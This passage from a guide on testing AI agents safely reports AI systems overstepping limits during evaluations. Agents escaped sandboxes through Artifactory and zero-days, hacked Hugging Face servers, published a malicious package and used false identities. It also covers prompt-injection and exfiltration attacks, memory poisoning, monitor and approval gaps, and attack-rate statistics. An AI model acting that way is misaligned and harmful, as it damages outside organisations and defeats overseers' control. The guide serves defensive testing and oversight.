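In those cases the boundary's rule was too coarse to stop the traffic, while in others the designers had overlooked a path. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that data could reach the public internet from ChatGPT's supposedly isolated code environment. Underhill's *Check Point Research Reveals ChatGPT Data Exfiltration Flaw* (2026) identifies the route as the system that looks up internet addresses.

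Address lookups also carried data out of Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* describes an attack that began with a public web form for prospective customers. The form's contents became a customer record, and an agent that later processed the record followed instructions hidden in it and leaked details such as company names and deal sizes. The lookups evaded a Salesforce control that removed untrusted links. The company Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing it in August.

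Data can also leave an isolated container through a shared service inside the provider's own network. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that ChatGPT ran each account's code in a separate container that could not contact the other containers or the open internet. But all the containers could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and each could attach notes there that any other container could read. Check Point's researchers used these notes to pass instructions to a victim's session and collect the victim's email data. The victim first had to use a prompt or shared conversation from the attacker, but then saw only an ordinary reply. OpenAI has since closed this route.

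Such leaks can be hard for a customer to detect. In the ShadowLeak attack, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers, ChatGPT's research agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so an employer that monitored only its employees' browsers and computers might have found no trace of the leak.

These cases were demonstrations by researchers, several of whom work for companies that sell security products. They prove that the routes existed but not that criminals used them. They also give a team reviewing its allowlist a reason to also check who else can read what each permitted service stores. The support company, for example, might find that every customer's sandbox can read and write the same comment field in its billing service.

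### Misuse of authorised tools

In all the cases so far, data went somewhere the designers had not intended. An attacker can also use a tool for the kind of action it was built to perform. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) measured how often such attacks succeed when agents use ordinary business services such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira.

Their benchmark has 215 scenarios covering 24 services. Each run has four steps:

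1. An attacker model receives the user's request, a description of the service's tools and the type of attack to attempt. It writes a text to plant, such as a line in a customer note.
2. Software places the text in a mock version of the service.
3. The agent under test carries out the user's harmless request and reads the planted text along the way.
4. A judge model reads the record of tool calls and the final reply, and decides whether the attack succeeded fully, partly or not at all.

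If the attack fails, the attacker model receives the judge's explanation and tries again, up to five times in all.

Most of these attacks exploit details that the user left open. In one example, a user asks the agent to update a customer's record and email a summary to the account owner. A planted note in the record gives a new address for such summaries, and the agent sends the summary there. The user had asked for an email, and the agent was allowed to send one. Other attacks change the body of the message instead of the recipient, or get the agent to include the attacker's link in its reply. The link attacks need no unauthorised tool call, so a tool's permission check doesn't stop them.

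Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the eight models, with attacks succeeding at least partly in 32 percent of scenarios. The rate was 64 to 73 percent for the three versions of GPT-5.4, 79 to 81 percent for the three Gemini models, and 80 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Another 50 scenarios tested whether text planted in one service could cause an action in another, and Haiku failed 68 percent of them. An allowlist is unlikely to help much there, since the agent has permission to use both services.

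The exact rates warrant caution. Dingeto and Leeney call them an upper bound because, of 1,731 candidate scenarios, they kept only those in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly succeeded. This selection probably also exaggerates the gap between Haiku and Sonnet, which they attribute to differences in training. Haiku was both the attacker and the judge, and no success check inspected the mock services. But in a sample of 178 attempts, a second judge from another company agreed with Haiku 92 percent of the time on whether harm had occurred.

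Newer models may resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. With permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average against the latest Claude models and 19 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the testers developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the new ones, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

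*AgentRedBench* also tested two further types of attack, in which the planted text asked the agent to change an extra field or use an extra tool that the user's request had explicitly ruled out, for example with "update ONLY the description". These attacks succeeded between 0 and 2 percent of the time on every model, so clear requests evidently help. However, they are still instructions to a model rather than deterministic controls, and a busy support employee will not list everything the assistant should leave alone.

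### Harm after the sandbox has closed

A sandbox cannot contain harms that happen after the agent has finished. If the support assistant tells a customer to fix a failed export by deleting her invoice archive, the damage happens on her computer when she follows the advice, without any harmful command having run on the company's server.

Similarly, a sandbox contains an agent's code only until a developer merges it into the product, after which it runs with the product's permissions and on real data. NVIDIA describes agents that read a bug report, write and test a repair, and submit it for a person to review. A harmful addition to the repair could pass every test, because the tests show only that the repair does what they check. Shan and colleagues included a scenario in which the agent installs a package whose name differs slightly from a popular one's. A reviewer could easily miss such a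 name in a long list of changes, so new packages deserve separate approval.

Memory lets an attack outlast the session in which it began. Many agents save notes about users and earlier work. These notes are useful only if they survive when the harness destroys the sandbox, so a false note survives too. Shan and colleagues give the example of telling an agent that backups belong in a folder that actually holds system settings, which might lead it to write files there later. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists memory poisoning among four successful attacks on agents that separate research teams published within ten days in July 2026.

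Memory also gives an attacker more data to steal. Rehberger's attack used Claude's ability to search past conversations, so a single injection could reach text from an unrelated session.

For the support assistant, developers could make the standing instructions read-only and record the source of each note. The assistant would then have access to a note from a customer's ticket only when working on that customer's tickets. A hostile customer could still poison the notes from her own tickets, but they would not affect the assistant's work for other customers.

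Third parties are the hardest to protect, because the company's boundaries don't extend to them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes attacks on ChatGPT that collected addresses from a victim's inbox and used them to spread. An attacker could steal data from any service connected to the assistant, such as a mailbox, a shared drive or a team chat, and plant new instructions there. If the support assistant emailed such instructions to a customer whose own assistant reads her email, her assistant would be infected too.

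Limiting who receives the assistant's mail and how many messages it can send per ticket would slow the spread of the harmful text, and neither limit depends on recognising that text.

### Controls for what isolation leaves

Narrower permissions are the most dependable remedy for a misused tool because they can replace a judgement with a rule that software can enforce. NVIDIA recommends giving an agent no more access than the person using it has. For the support assistant, that limit is too loose, because a support employee can open every customer's invoices and an attacker would gain the same access through a hostile ticket. The token broker's limit of one customer per ticket is safer.

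The same approach works for recipients. Dingeto and Leeney suggest tying a reply to the sender of the original message, so that the agent never takes an address from the text it has read. This would keep the summary in their example from being diverted if the software filled in the account owner's address from the customer record. It would not prevent false statements in the message body.

*Separating untrusted text from the power to act* breaks up the combination behind many of the leaks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* locates the danger where outside text can control something that has both access to confidential data and an unrestricted way out. The support assistant needs to read tickets, look up records and send mail, but one component doesn't have to do it all. Developers could have one model read the ticket with no tools at all and fill in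 a short form:

- The type of fault, chosen from a fixed list.
- The invoice number, which must belong to the customer who filed the ticket.
- The date of the failed export.

Ordinary software checks the form and passes it to a second model, which has the tools but never reads the ticket. A hostile customer might still cause a wrong entry, such as an incorrect date, but she can't send the second model a paragraph of instructions because the form has no field for one. The design is somewhat less useful, since a customer with an unusual problem may not fit the form. The diagnostic script's output would need to be handled the same way, or an attacker could put the instructions in a log file.

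*Output checks* inspect what an application is about to send. Software can search each outgoing email for invoice numbers that belong to other customers, and show links as plain text so readers see the real address. These checks work well when the harm has a recognisable form. Bad advice usually has no such form, so a company may need a second model to screen replies and a specialist to read a sample.

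Developers can also check incoming text. Dingeto and Leeney trained a small detector called AgentRedGuard to examine the results of tool calls before the agent reads them. On scenarios where attacks had already succeeded, it reduced the attack success rate from about 87 percent to 11 percent for three models. It raised no false alarms on 110 harmless results, although a sample that small can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to 2.7 percent.

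But the test replayed the same attack texts with the detector switched on, so the attacker could not rewrite them to evade it. Nasr and colleagues found that published defences often looked strong in tests like this and then failed once attackers could adapt. The detector also caught 99 percent of attacks written by models that had supplied its training examples, but only 86 to 90 percent of attacks written by other models. Both researchers work at StackOne Technologies and designed the benchmark as well as the detector. AgentRedGuard could be a useful extra layer, but it is a poor substitute for narrow permissions.

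Software can also track where data came from. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new file. If the agent copies confidential rows into a report, the monitor treats the report as confidential from then on, whatever its name. Using the monitor to block actions reduced the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out from 43 to 5 percent, with only slight disruption to legitimate work. With this information, a boundary's rule can distinguish between two emails that look the same from outside.

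### What human approval adds

Some actions vary too much for a rule to cover and are too serious to leave to a model, so the usual approach is to pause the agent and ask a person.

Shan and colleagues added what they call a human-in-the-loop layer to OpenClaw and tested it on 47 attack scenarios. The layer checks each tool call before it runs. It allows known safe commands, looks for signs of disguised commands, compares the call with a list of risky patterns and blocks certain actions outside the sandbox. Under the strict setting used in the tests, a person had to approve any call of medium risk or above.

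Without the layer, the share of attacks OpenClaw stopped ranged from 17 percent with DeepSeek V3.2 to 83 percent with Claude Opus 4.6. With the layer, it ranged from 19 to 92 percent. The layer stopped eight more attacks for GPT 5.3 Codex, four more for Claude, and one or two more for each of the other models. The choice of model therefore mattered far more than the layer. The layer also examined each call separately, so it could miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps.

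The study provides little evidence about human judgement, despite its name, because Shan and colleagues leave testing with real people in the approval role to future work. Their figures measure how often the rules caught an attack. The benefit in practice would depend on how people responded to the approval requests.

Claude Code's users pay less attention as they receive more permission requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic reported that by August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests they do read when the question seems worth their time.

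To test people's attention directly, Anthropic then hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was a general coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a model reviews each command, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. People caught six that the automated check had missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

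Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the automated check still missed 11 percent. He worries more about injected instructions than about accidents, and the dangerous commands in this experiment did not come from an attacker trying to fool the check.

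Other experiments found people much more alert:

| | Anthropic | Yan | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people from outside the software industry | 20 volunteers for each screen design |
| Harmful requests | One in a coding session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Harmful requests refused | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45% with an ordinary request, 76% with the consequences spelled out |

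The mix of requests may explain much of the difference. People soon learn to watch for harmful requests when half of them are harmful, but a single one among dozens of routine requests takes them by surprise. This is only a plausible explanation, because the studies also used different tasks and different kinds of harm. In normal use, harmful requests should be rarer than in any of these experiments.

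Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also tested a popular remedy for fatigue, setting rules in advance. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day in which it tried to do things nobody had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. One group of 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They received fewer requests but stopped only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions, compared with 60 percent in the group that decided on each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes. They felt no less in control than the other participants.

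Approval requests can fail even when the reviewer is not fatigued, because they often leave out what the reviewer needs to know. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted note causes the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so a reviewer who sees only those details cannot tell that the report contains more than the totals. A proxy that checks only the destination has the same limitation.

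*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* finds the same weakness in real incidents. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. Some reports involved both.

People seem to approve fewer harmful requests when they see more information. Hossain and colleagues tried four designs. Participants approved 55 percent of harmful requests when they saw only a short description, 43 percent when the request included the exact details of the action, and 33 percent when they also saw their original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. They approved 24 percent with a fourth design, which stated the consequence in a sentence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice data.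 With so few participants, the difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. Decisions also took about twice as long as with the short description, 33 seconds instead of 16, and participants rejected slightly more legitimate requests. A support employee who faced 50 such decisions a day would spend nearly half an hour on them and might well start skimming.

Developers should therefore ask for approval rarely. They should also be careful about treating past approvals as permission for future actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. *Are You Sure?* (2026), which tested how easily 303 people could be deceived through a compromised agent, recommends warnings that interrupt the user and are easy to verify.

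For the support assistant, a change to a customer's contact details would be a good candidate for approval. It is rare, it can redirect every later invoice, and an employee can verify it by calling the phone number already on record. The approval request should show the old address, the new address and the ticket that prompted the request. Routine replies to the customer who filed the ticket would go out without approval, within the limits on records and recipients.

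The team should also test the approval step. A tester could put one hostile change of address among 50 ordinary requests in the replica and have real support employees work through them. The employees should agree to take part but not be told which request is hostile. If most of them approve it, the company should not count approval as a control for that harm.

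## When the test environment itself causes harm

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. This happened during automated capability tests, not human red-team sessions. In these tests, software gives a model a hard task, lets it work unattended and scores the result. To measure the most the models could do, both companies had left out safeguards that protect their commercial products. The models were also acting as attackers, whereas in a red-team test of the support assistant the model is the target.

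Any test that relies on isolation can fail in the same way. If the support assistant's replica has a forgotten connection to the outside, a tester who persuades the assistant to email an invoice to a stranger has sent a real email. A script written to attack a mock server may attack a real one. An automated test may start thousands of runs overnight. Human testers can notice something odd and stop, but they also depend on what they have been told about the network.

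### An open connection that nobody knew about

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Claude broke into real systems in six of them, which made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag.

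| | Shared company name | Harmful package | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | An internal research model |
| Runs | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| How it reached a real system | The invented target had the same name as a real website | The model published a package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software | The model couldn't reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others |
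| Harm | Stolen credentials, and access to several hundred rows of live data | 15 real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one company to get further into its systems | A break-in at one company's application |
| Response to signs that the target was real | Recognised them and carried on | Considered them, then decided it was in a simulation | Decided the target was real and stopped |

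The earliest incident dates from April, so Anthropic took about three months to find it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had noticed nothing, so a testing team can't count on victims to complain. Occasional spot checks wouldn't have helped much either, because a random sample of 1,000 transcripts had only about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six runs.

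### How a false statement widened the scope

The test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. Anthropic had told Claude in every prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

Together, these mistakes changed which targets the models treated as permitted. If an environment has no internet access, every machine that a program can reach from it must belong to the exercise. A real company's login page then looks like part of the test, especially since test designers often include realistic details. The false statement that there was no internet access in effect put the whole internet in scope, though nobody had decided to do so.

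Mythos 5 continued to believe the false statement despite good evidence against it. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was not on the real internet, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections, and partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026. When automated scanners began installing the package, the model treated them as part of the exercise.

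Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. It thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. That is plausible, but Anthropic has not reported testing it, and the explanation suits the company. The explanation also doesn't account for the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the target was real and kept attacking. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that three incidents in different tests are not a controlled comparison.

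A Forescout manager draws the more general lesson in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* that the boundaries described in the instructions differed from those the technology enforced. The same mismatch could mislead a human tester. If the support company's network diagram shows no outside connection, a tester who finds a mail server will assume it is the stand-in.

The rules of engagement should list the machines that testers may attack and put everything else out of bounds. This protects outsiders even when the network diagram is wrong. If a model does the attacking, its prompt should contain the same list and tell it to stop and report if it reaches anything else. The prompt should be accurate, but it is no substitute for a closed network.

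### The permitted path at OpenAI

OpenAI's models found a way past the barrier around their test environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them contact Artifactory, an internal service that downloaded packages over its own internet connection and supplied them to the agents. Artifactory was the only permitted path out of the sandbox, and, as with other allowed services, anyone who misused it could gain the access it had.

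Agents misused Artifactory in two ways. Many of them logged in with the same credential and could write to the service, so they used it as a message board to exchange notes with agents working on other tasks, which required no security flaw. They also found zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) and used them to make Artifactory pass their requests to the internet.

On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet from that machine. The network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent then went through Artifactory instead.

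The agents were working on ExploitGym, a difficult security test, and some of them looked for its answers on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI didn't connect its tests with the break-in until 20 July.

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble long before that. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

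- *8 May.* An agent in a training run couldn't open the online files that its task required. It tried and failed to reach them through Artifactory, and left a file there.
- *12 and 13 May.* One agent left a note asking for a missing file, and others began finding such notes.
- *26 May.* Agents reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access.
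- *27 June.* A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- *5 July.* After heavy agent traffic had crashed Artifactory, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
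- *7 July.* The security tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although other employees had seen it in May and June. They repaired a compromised server and restarted the tests. If they had known that agents were sharing ways to escape their sandboxes, they might have asked whether the tests should depend on that server.

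OpenAI also ran these tests without several of its usual protections. It deliberately left out the filters that block dangerous security work, since they would have distorted the measurement. But it wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors either, which are models that read the reasoning another model writes as it works, even though a monitor that only alerts people need not change what a test measures.

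Based on tests it ran after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The investigators had already improved their monitoring with this incident in mind, so an earlier version might have done worse. OpenAI also found in its tests that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and system prompt.

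### Cases at Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that Google "even coaxed Gemini into gently savaging some websites".

According to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), agents created false identities and used them to manipulate people during security tests at the UK's AISI. ReversingLabs, a security company, says AISI's report covers 19 cases of unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI publishes Inspect and its sandboxing toolkit, so inexperience probably doesn't fully explain these incidents.

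### Checks before a run

Shortly before each run, a program inside the replica should try every way out. The team first sets up a server and a mailbox on the public internet that it owns. The program then attempts to:

1. connect to the server, both by name and by numerical address;
2. look up an internet name that only the team's server can answer;
3. have each permitted service fetch a page from the server;
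4. send an email to the mailbox.

If any connection attempt from the test environment reaches the server, the run doesn't start. The team should also make the same attempts from an ordinary connected computer, where they should succeed, because a broken server could make an open network look closed. One named person should be responsible for this test even when a supplier builds the environment, since Anthropic and Irregular both failed to notice the open connection.

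Such a test would very probably have exposed Anthropic's problem. It would not have found the unknown flaws in Artifactory, and OpenAI had tested its sandbox. A permitted service is safer if it has few capabilities that an agent could exploit. The support assistant's replica could get its packages from a read-only copy on a server with no outside connection. Agents with ordinary access couldn't leave notes there, and one that took over the server would still have no route to the internet.

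The names of invented companies, customers and websites need care too. A made-up company can easily share its name with a real one, as happened to Anthropic. Internet standards reserve names ending in ".test" and ".example" for uses like this, so nobody can register them. Choosing an unused name isn't enough, because somebody might register it during the test. The package that Mythos 5 published was named in the fictional company's instructions but did not exist on PyPI until the model created it. The team should serve invented packages inside the replica and block the public registry.

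*Separating runs* keeps one agent's discovery from helping all the others. Each run needs its own credentials and its own copy of any service it can write to. The ChatGPT containers that could leave notes for each other through an internal package service had much the same weakness as OpenAI's test sandboxes. In a human red-team exercise, the support assistant's memory could connect two testers' sessions, so one tester might plant a false note and another might then report a leak that she could not have caused alone.

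Finally, the team should check that each task has a solution or a permitted way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely. A testing team can start by scoring "I could not complete this" as an acceptable answer and telling human testers that they can give it too.

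### Live monitoring and the authority to stop

Someone has to watch the logs during a test. Anthropic thinks real-time monitoring of its logs would have exposed the open connection sooner. For the support assistant, an alert should go off if any program contacts an unlisted address, scans the network, writes to a service it should only read, or uses a planted password outside the replica.

An alert is useful only if people act on it. At OpenAI, the tool worked on 27 June and responders correctly identified what was happening, but the run continued. Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments. In an August post that Alderson quotes, the company admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false positives, so flawed ones stayed in use longer than they should have.

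The rules of engagement should name a person who can stop a run without asking anyone else, and a deputy for when that person is unavailable. On a small team, the tester on duty might have this authority. A product manager waiting for the results is a poor choice, because stopping the run delays the release.

OpenAI has since given responders 30 minutes from being paged to establish that an alert of the most serious kind is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default that apparently applied on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run.

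Thirty minutes can still be too long. The package that Mythos 5 published was available for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time. The thirty minutes also start only when someone receives the alert. Software could cut the network immediately after an event that should never happen in a closed replica, such as a successful connection to the public internet, and people could investigate afterwards. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, Coder's chief executive proposes three lines of defence: automatic shutdown first, then a safety officer at each laboratory, then an outside body that sets standards and audits the other two.

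A script may leave programs, accounts or messages behind after the model's process ends, so to stop a run the team should also disconnect the environment, save the logs and disks as evidence, and cancel every credential the run could have touched. Axios reports that in a separate OpenAI test on 19 July, a model found signing keys left over from earlier agents' activity and used them to create a new administrator credential.

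Restarting a test needs a separate decision. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after responders found the compromise, and within a day it had lost control of the network again. It would be sensible to restart only once someone can explain how the agent got out and has shown that the route is closed. That person should see all earlier alerts, including those that colleagues dismissed. If the test has reached an outside organisation, somebody must also tell that organisation promptly, which is easier if the rules already specify who.

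### Whether a better sandbox would have been enough

Coder's chief executive considers the talk of an escape a distraction. He argues that OpenAI's sandbox was poorly built and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek says he believes an openly available model from 2025, with suitable attack software, could do something similar in most networks.

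Much evidence supports this view. Anthropic's models used a connection that should not have existed. OpenAI gave many sandboxes the same credential and let them write to a shared service. Green adds that when OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, it left a weeks-old Linux flaw unpatched. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) notes that, as late as March 2026, every successful escape in Marchand and colleagues' benchmark relied on known weaknesses.

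But the claim that a proper sandbox would have held is hard to check. Coder's chief executive tried to score OpenAI's environment on a published scale with seven layers, from the isolation of the machine to the quality of the logs. He rated the network boundary 2 out of 4, because ordinary software enforced it, and credential handling 0 or 1. He found no public information about the limits on files and resources. Coder sells environments for running code, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

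Others think isolation alone isn't enough. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which concluded after trying GPT-5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". According to the company, such a machine exposes too much software to attack, and even a display adds more. Schneier gives no success rates. The finding counts against treating an ordinary virtual machine as a safe default, but it also partly supports building better sandboxes, since developers can remove the display and other devices that a test doesn't need.

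The zero-days in Artifactory are harder to blame on poor construction, because no team can patch a flaw that the manufacturer hasn't discovered. But a team can arrange its controls so that one flaw isn't enough to defeat them. OpenAI says its new network controls follow this principle, so a compromised sandbox or supporting service should no longer give access to the internet by itself.

Green, a cryptographer, raises a problem that isolating each agent more strictly would not solve. In a passage that Willison quotes, he observes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. He thinks the same behavior could produce a worm if the agents shared email or documents instead of a cache, a danger that Greshake and colleagues raised in 2023. The support assistant has to read tickets and send email,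 so its developers can't remove those channels without giving up the product.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, considers limits on what an agent can do with its authorised tools as important as the sandbox. In its example, an agent was allowed to use a booking service but was not restricted in whose reservation it could act on. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the model's training as a further layer of protection against harm that the sandbox's rules permit.

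Security specialists and AI safety researchers tend to disagree about that further layer. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) seek a middle ground. They note that the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend.

Better-built sandboxes would almost certainly have prevented Anthropic's incidents. At OpenAI, stopping the run on 27 June might well have been enough to protect Hugging Face, whatever flaws remained in Artifactory. But building a sandbox well is evidently difficult, even after a warning. Green reports that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. Security specialists already knew about that route, and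 NVIDIA's January guidance had recommended restricting it. Even if sandboxes fail only when they are built badly, developers should plan for that to happen sometimes.

The precautions a team needs beyond a sandbox depend on the model and the task. A week of human red-teaming on the support assistant, with the model's usual safeguards in place, needs a closed replica, a test of every way out of it, and someone with the authority to stop the exercise. Asking a highly capable model to break into systems with its safeguards removed is much riskier. That test needs machines and networks that share nothing with the company's live systems, and most companies that build applications would do better to leave it to specialists.

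## What the results of a test prove

After a test, the team must work out what the results mean for the live product. A successful attack that the testers can repeat proves that the replica has a flaw. A failed attack proves much less, because another person or another wording might have succeeded. Most teams summarise both kinds of result as an attack success rate, which readers can easily overinterpret.

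Suppose testers file 300 hostile tickets in the replica of the support assistant, and 6 of them make the assistant email another customer's invoice data. The attack success rate per attempt is then 2 percent.

### One attempt or many

A customer can file more than one ticket, so the company also needs to know how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once. Suppose an attacker makes k attempts, each with probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

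If each attack attempt has a 2 percent chance of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 64 percent. A company could truthfully report either figure for the same product, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

The 2 percent is an estimate. Even if the 300 tickets were independent, 6 successes would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 4.3 percent for the true rate. At those rates, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts ranges from roughly 30 to 89 percent.

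Researchers sometimes compare success rates that rest on different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests and an older method on 31 percent. They collected 392 responses to each request with their own method and judged the most promising one, but judged only a single response with the older method. If a request has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful response on each try, 392 tries will produce at least one about 98 percent of the time, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

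Chouldechova and colleagues also tested a Llama 2 model without a jailbreak, putting each of 160 plain requests to it 50 times with its output set to vary widely. For 83 percent of the requests, their judge counted at least one response as harmful. Most of the jailbreaks in an earlier study of that model had scored below 60 percent. The two studies used different judges, but repeating a request evidently raises the success rate a lot, even without a jailbreak.

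Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for two models. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2 percent of cases with one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. The rates for the older Opus 4.8 were 0.5 and 5.5 percent. Someone who compared the older model's single-attempt rate with the newer model's 15-attempt rate would conclude that the attackers' success rate had quadrupled, when it had fallen on both measures.

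### When some scenarios are harder than others

The formula also assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable. Suppose that half of the scenarios are immune and attacks on the other half succeed 4 percent of the time. The average is still 2 percent per attempt. After 50 attempts, an attacker has an 87 percent chance of success in each vulnerable scenario and none in the others, which averages about 43.5 percent instead of 64 percent.

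Real results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If each attempt had the same 4.7 percent chance, the formula would give about 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the difference. The formula describes repeated attempts at a single task well, but it fails for the average of tasks that differ in difficulty. This is because early attempts succeed on the easy tasks, and the remaining attempts go to the hard ones.

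A team should therefore repeat its attempts within each scenario and report how many scenarios had a successful attack, instead of calculating that number from the average. The distinction also affects what developers do next, because an attack that succeeds half the time in one scenario calls for a specific repair, while a small chance of success in every scenario suggests a weakness in the model or in a shared control.

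### A test with no successes

Suppose the developers repair the flaw, the testers file another 300 tickets, and nothing leaks. The attack's true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1 percent, 300 independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. A higher rate would make a clean result less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1 percent the 95 percent upper confidence bound.

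Dividing 3 by the number of attempts, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives the same answer. It works because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the rule gives an upper bound of about 2.3 percent. The result is strong, but it's compatible with attackers succeeding in one in 50 similar scenarios.

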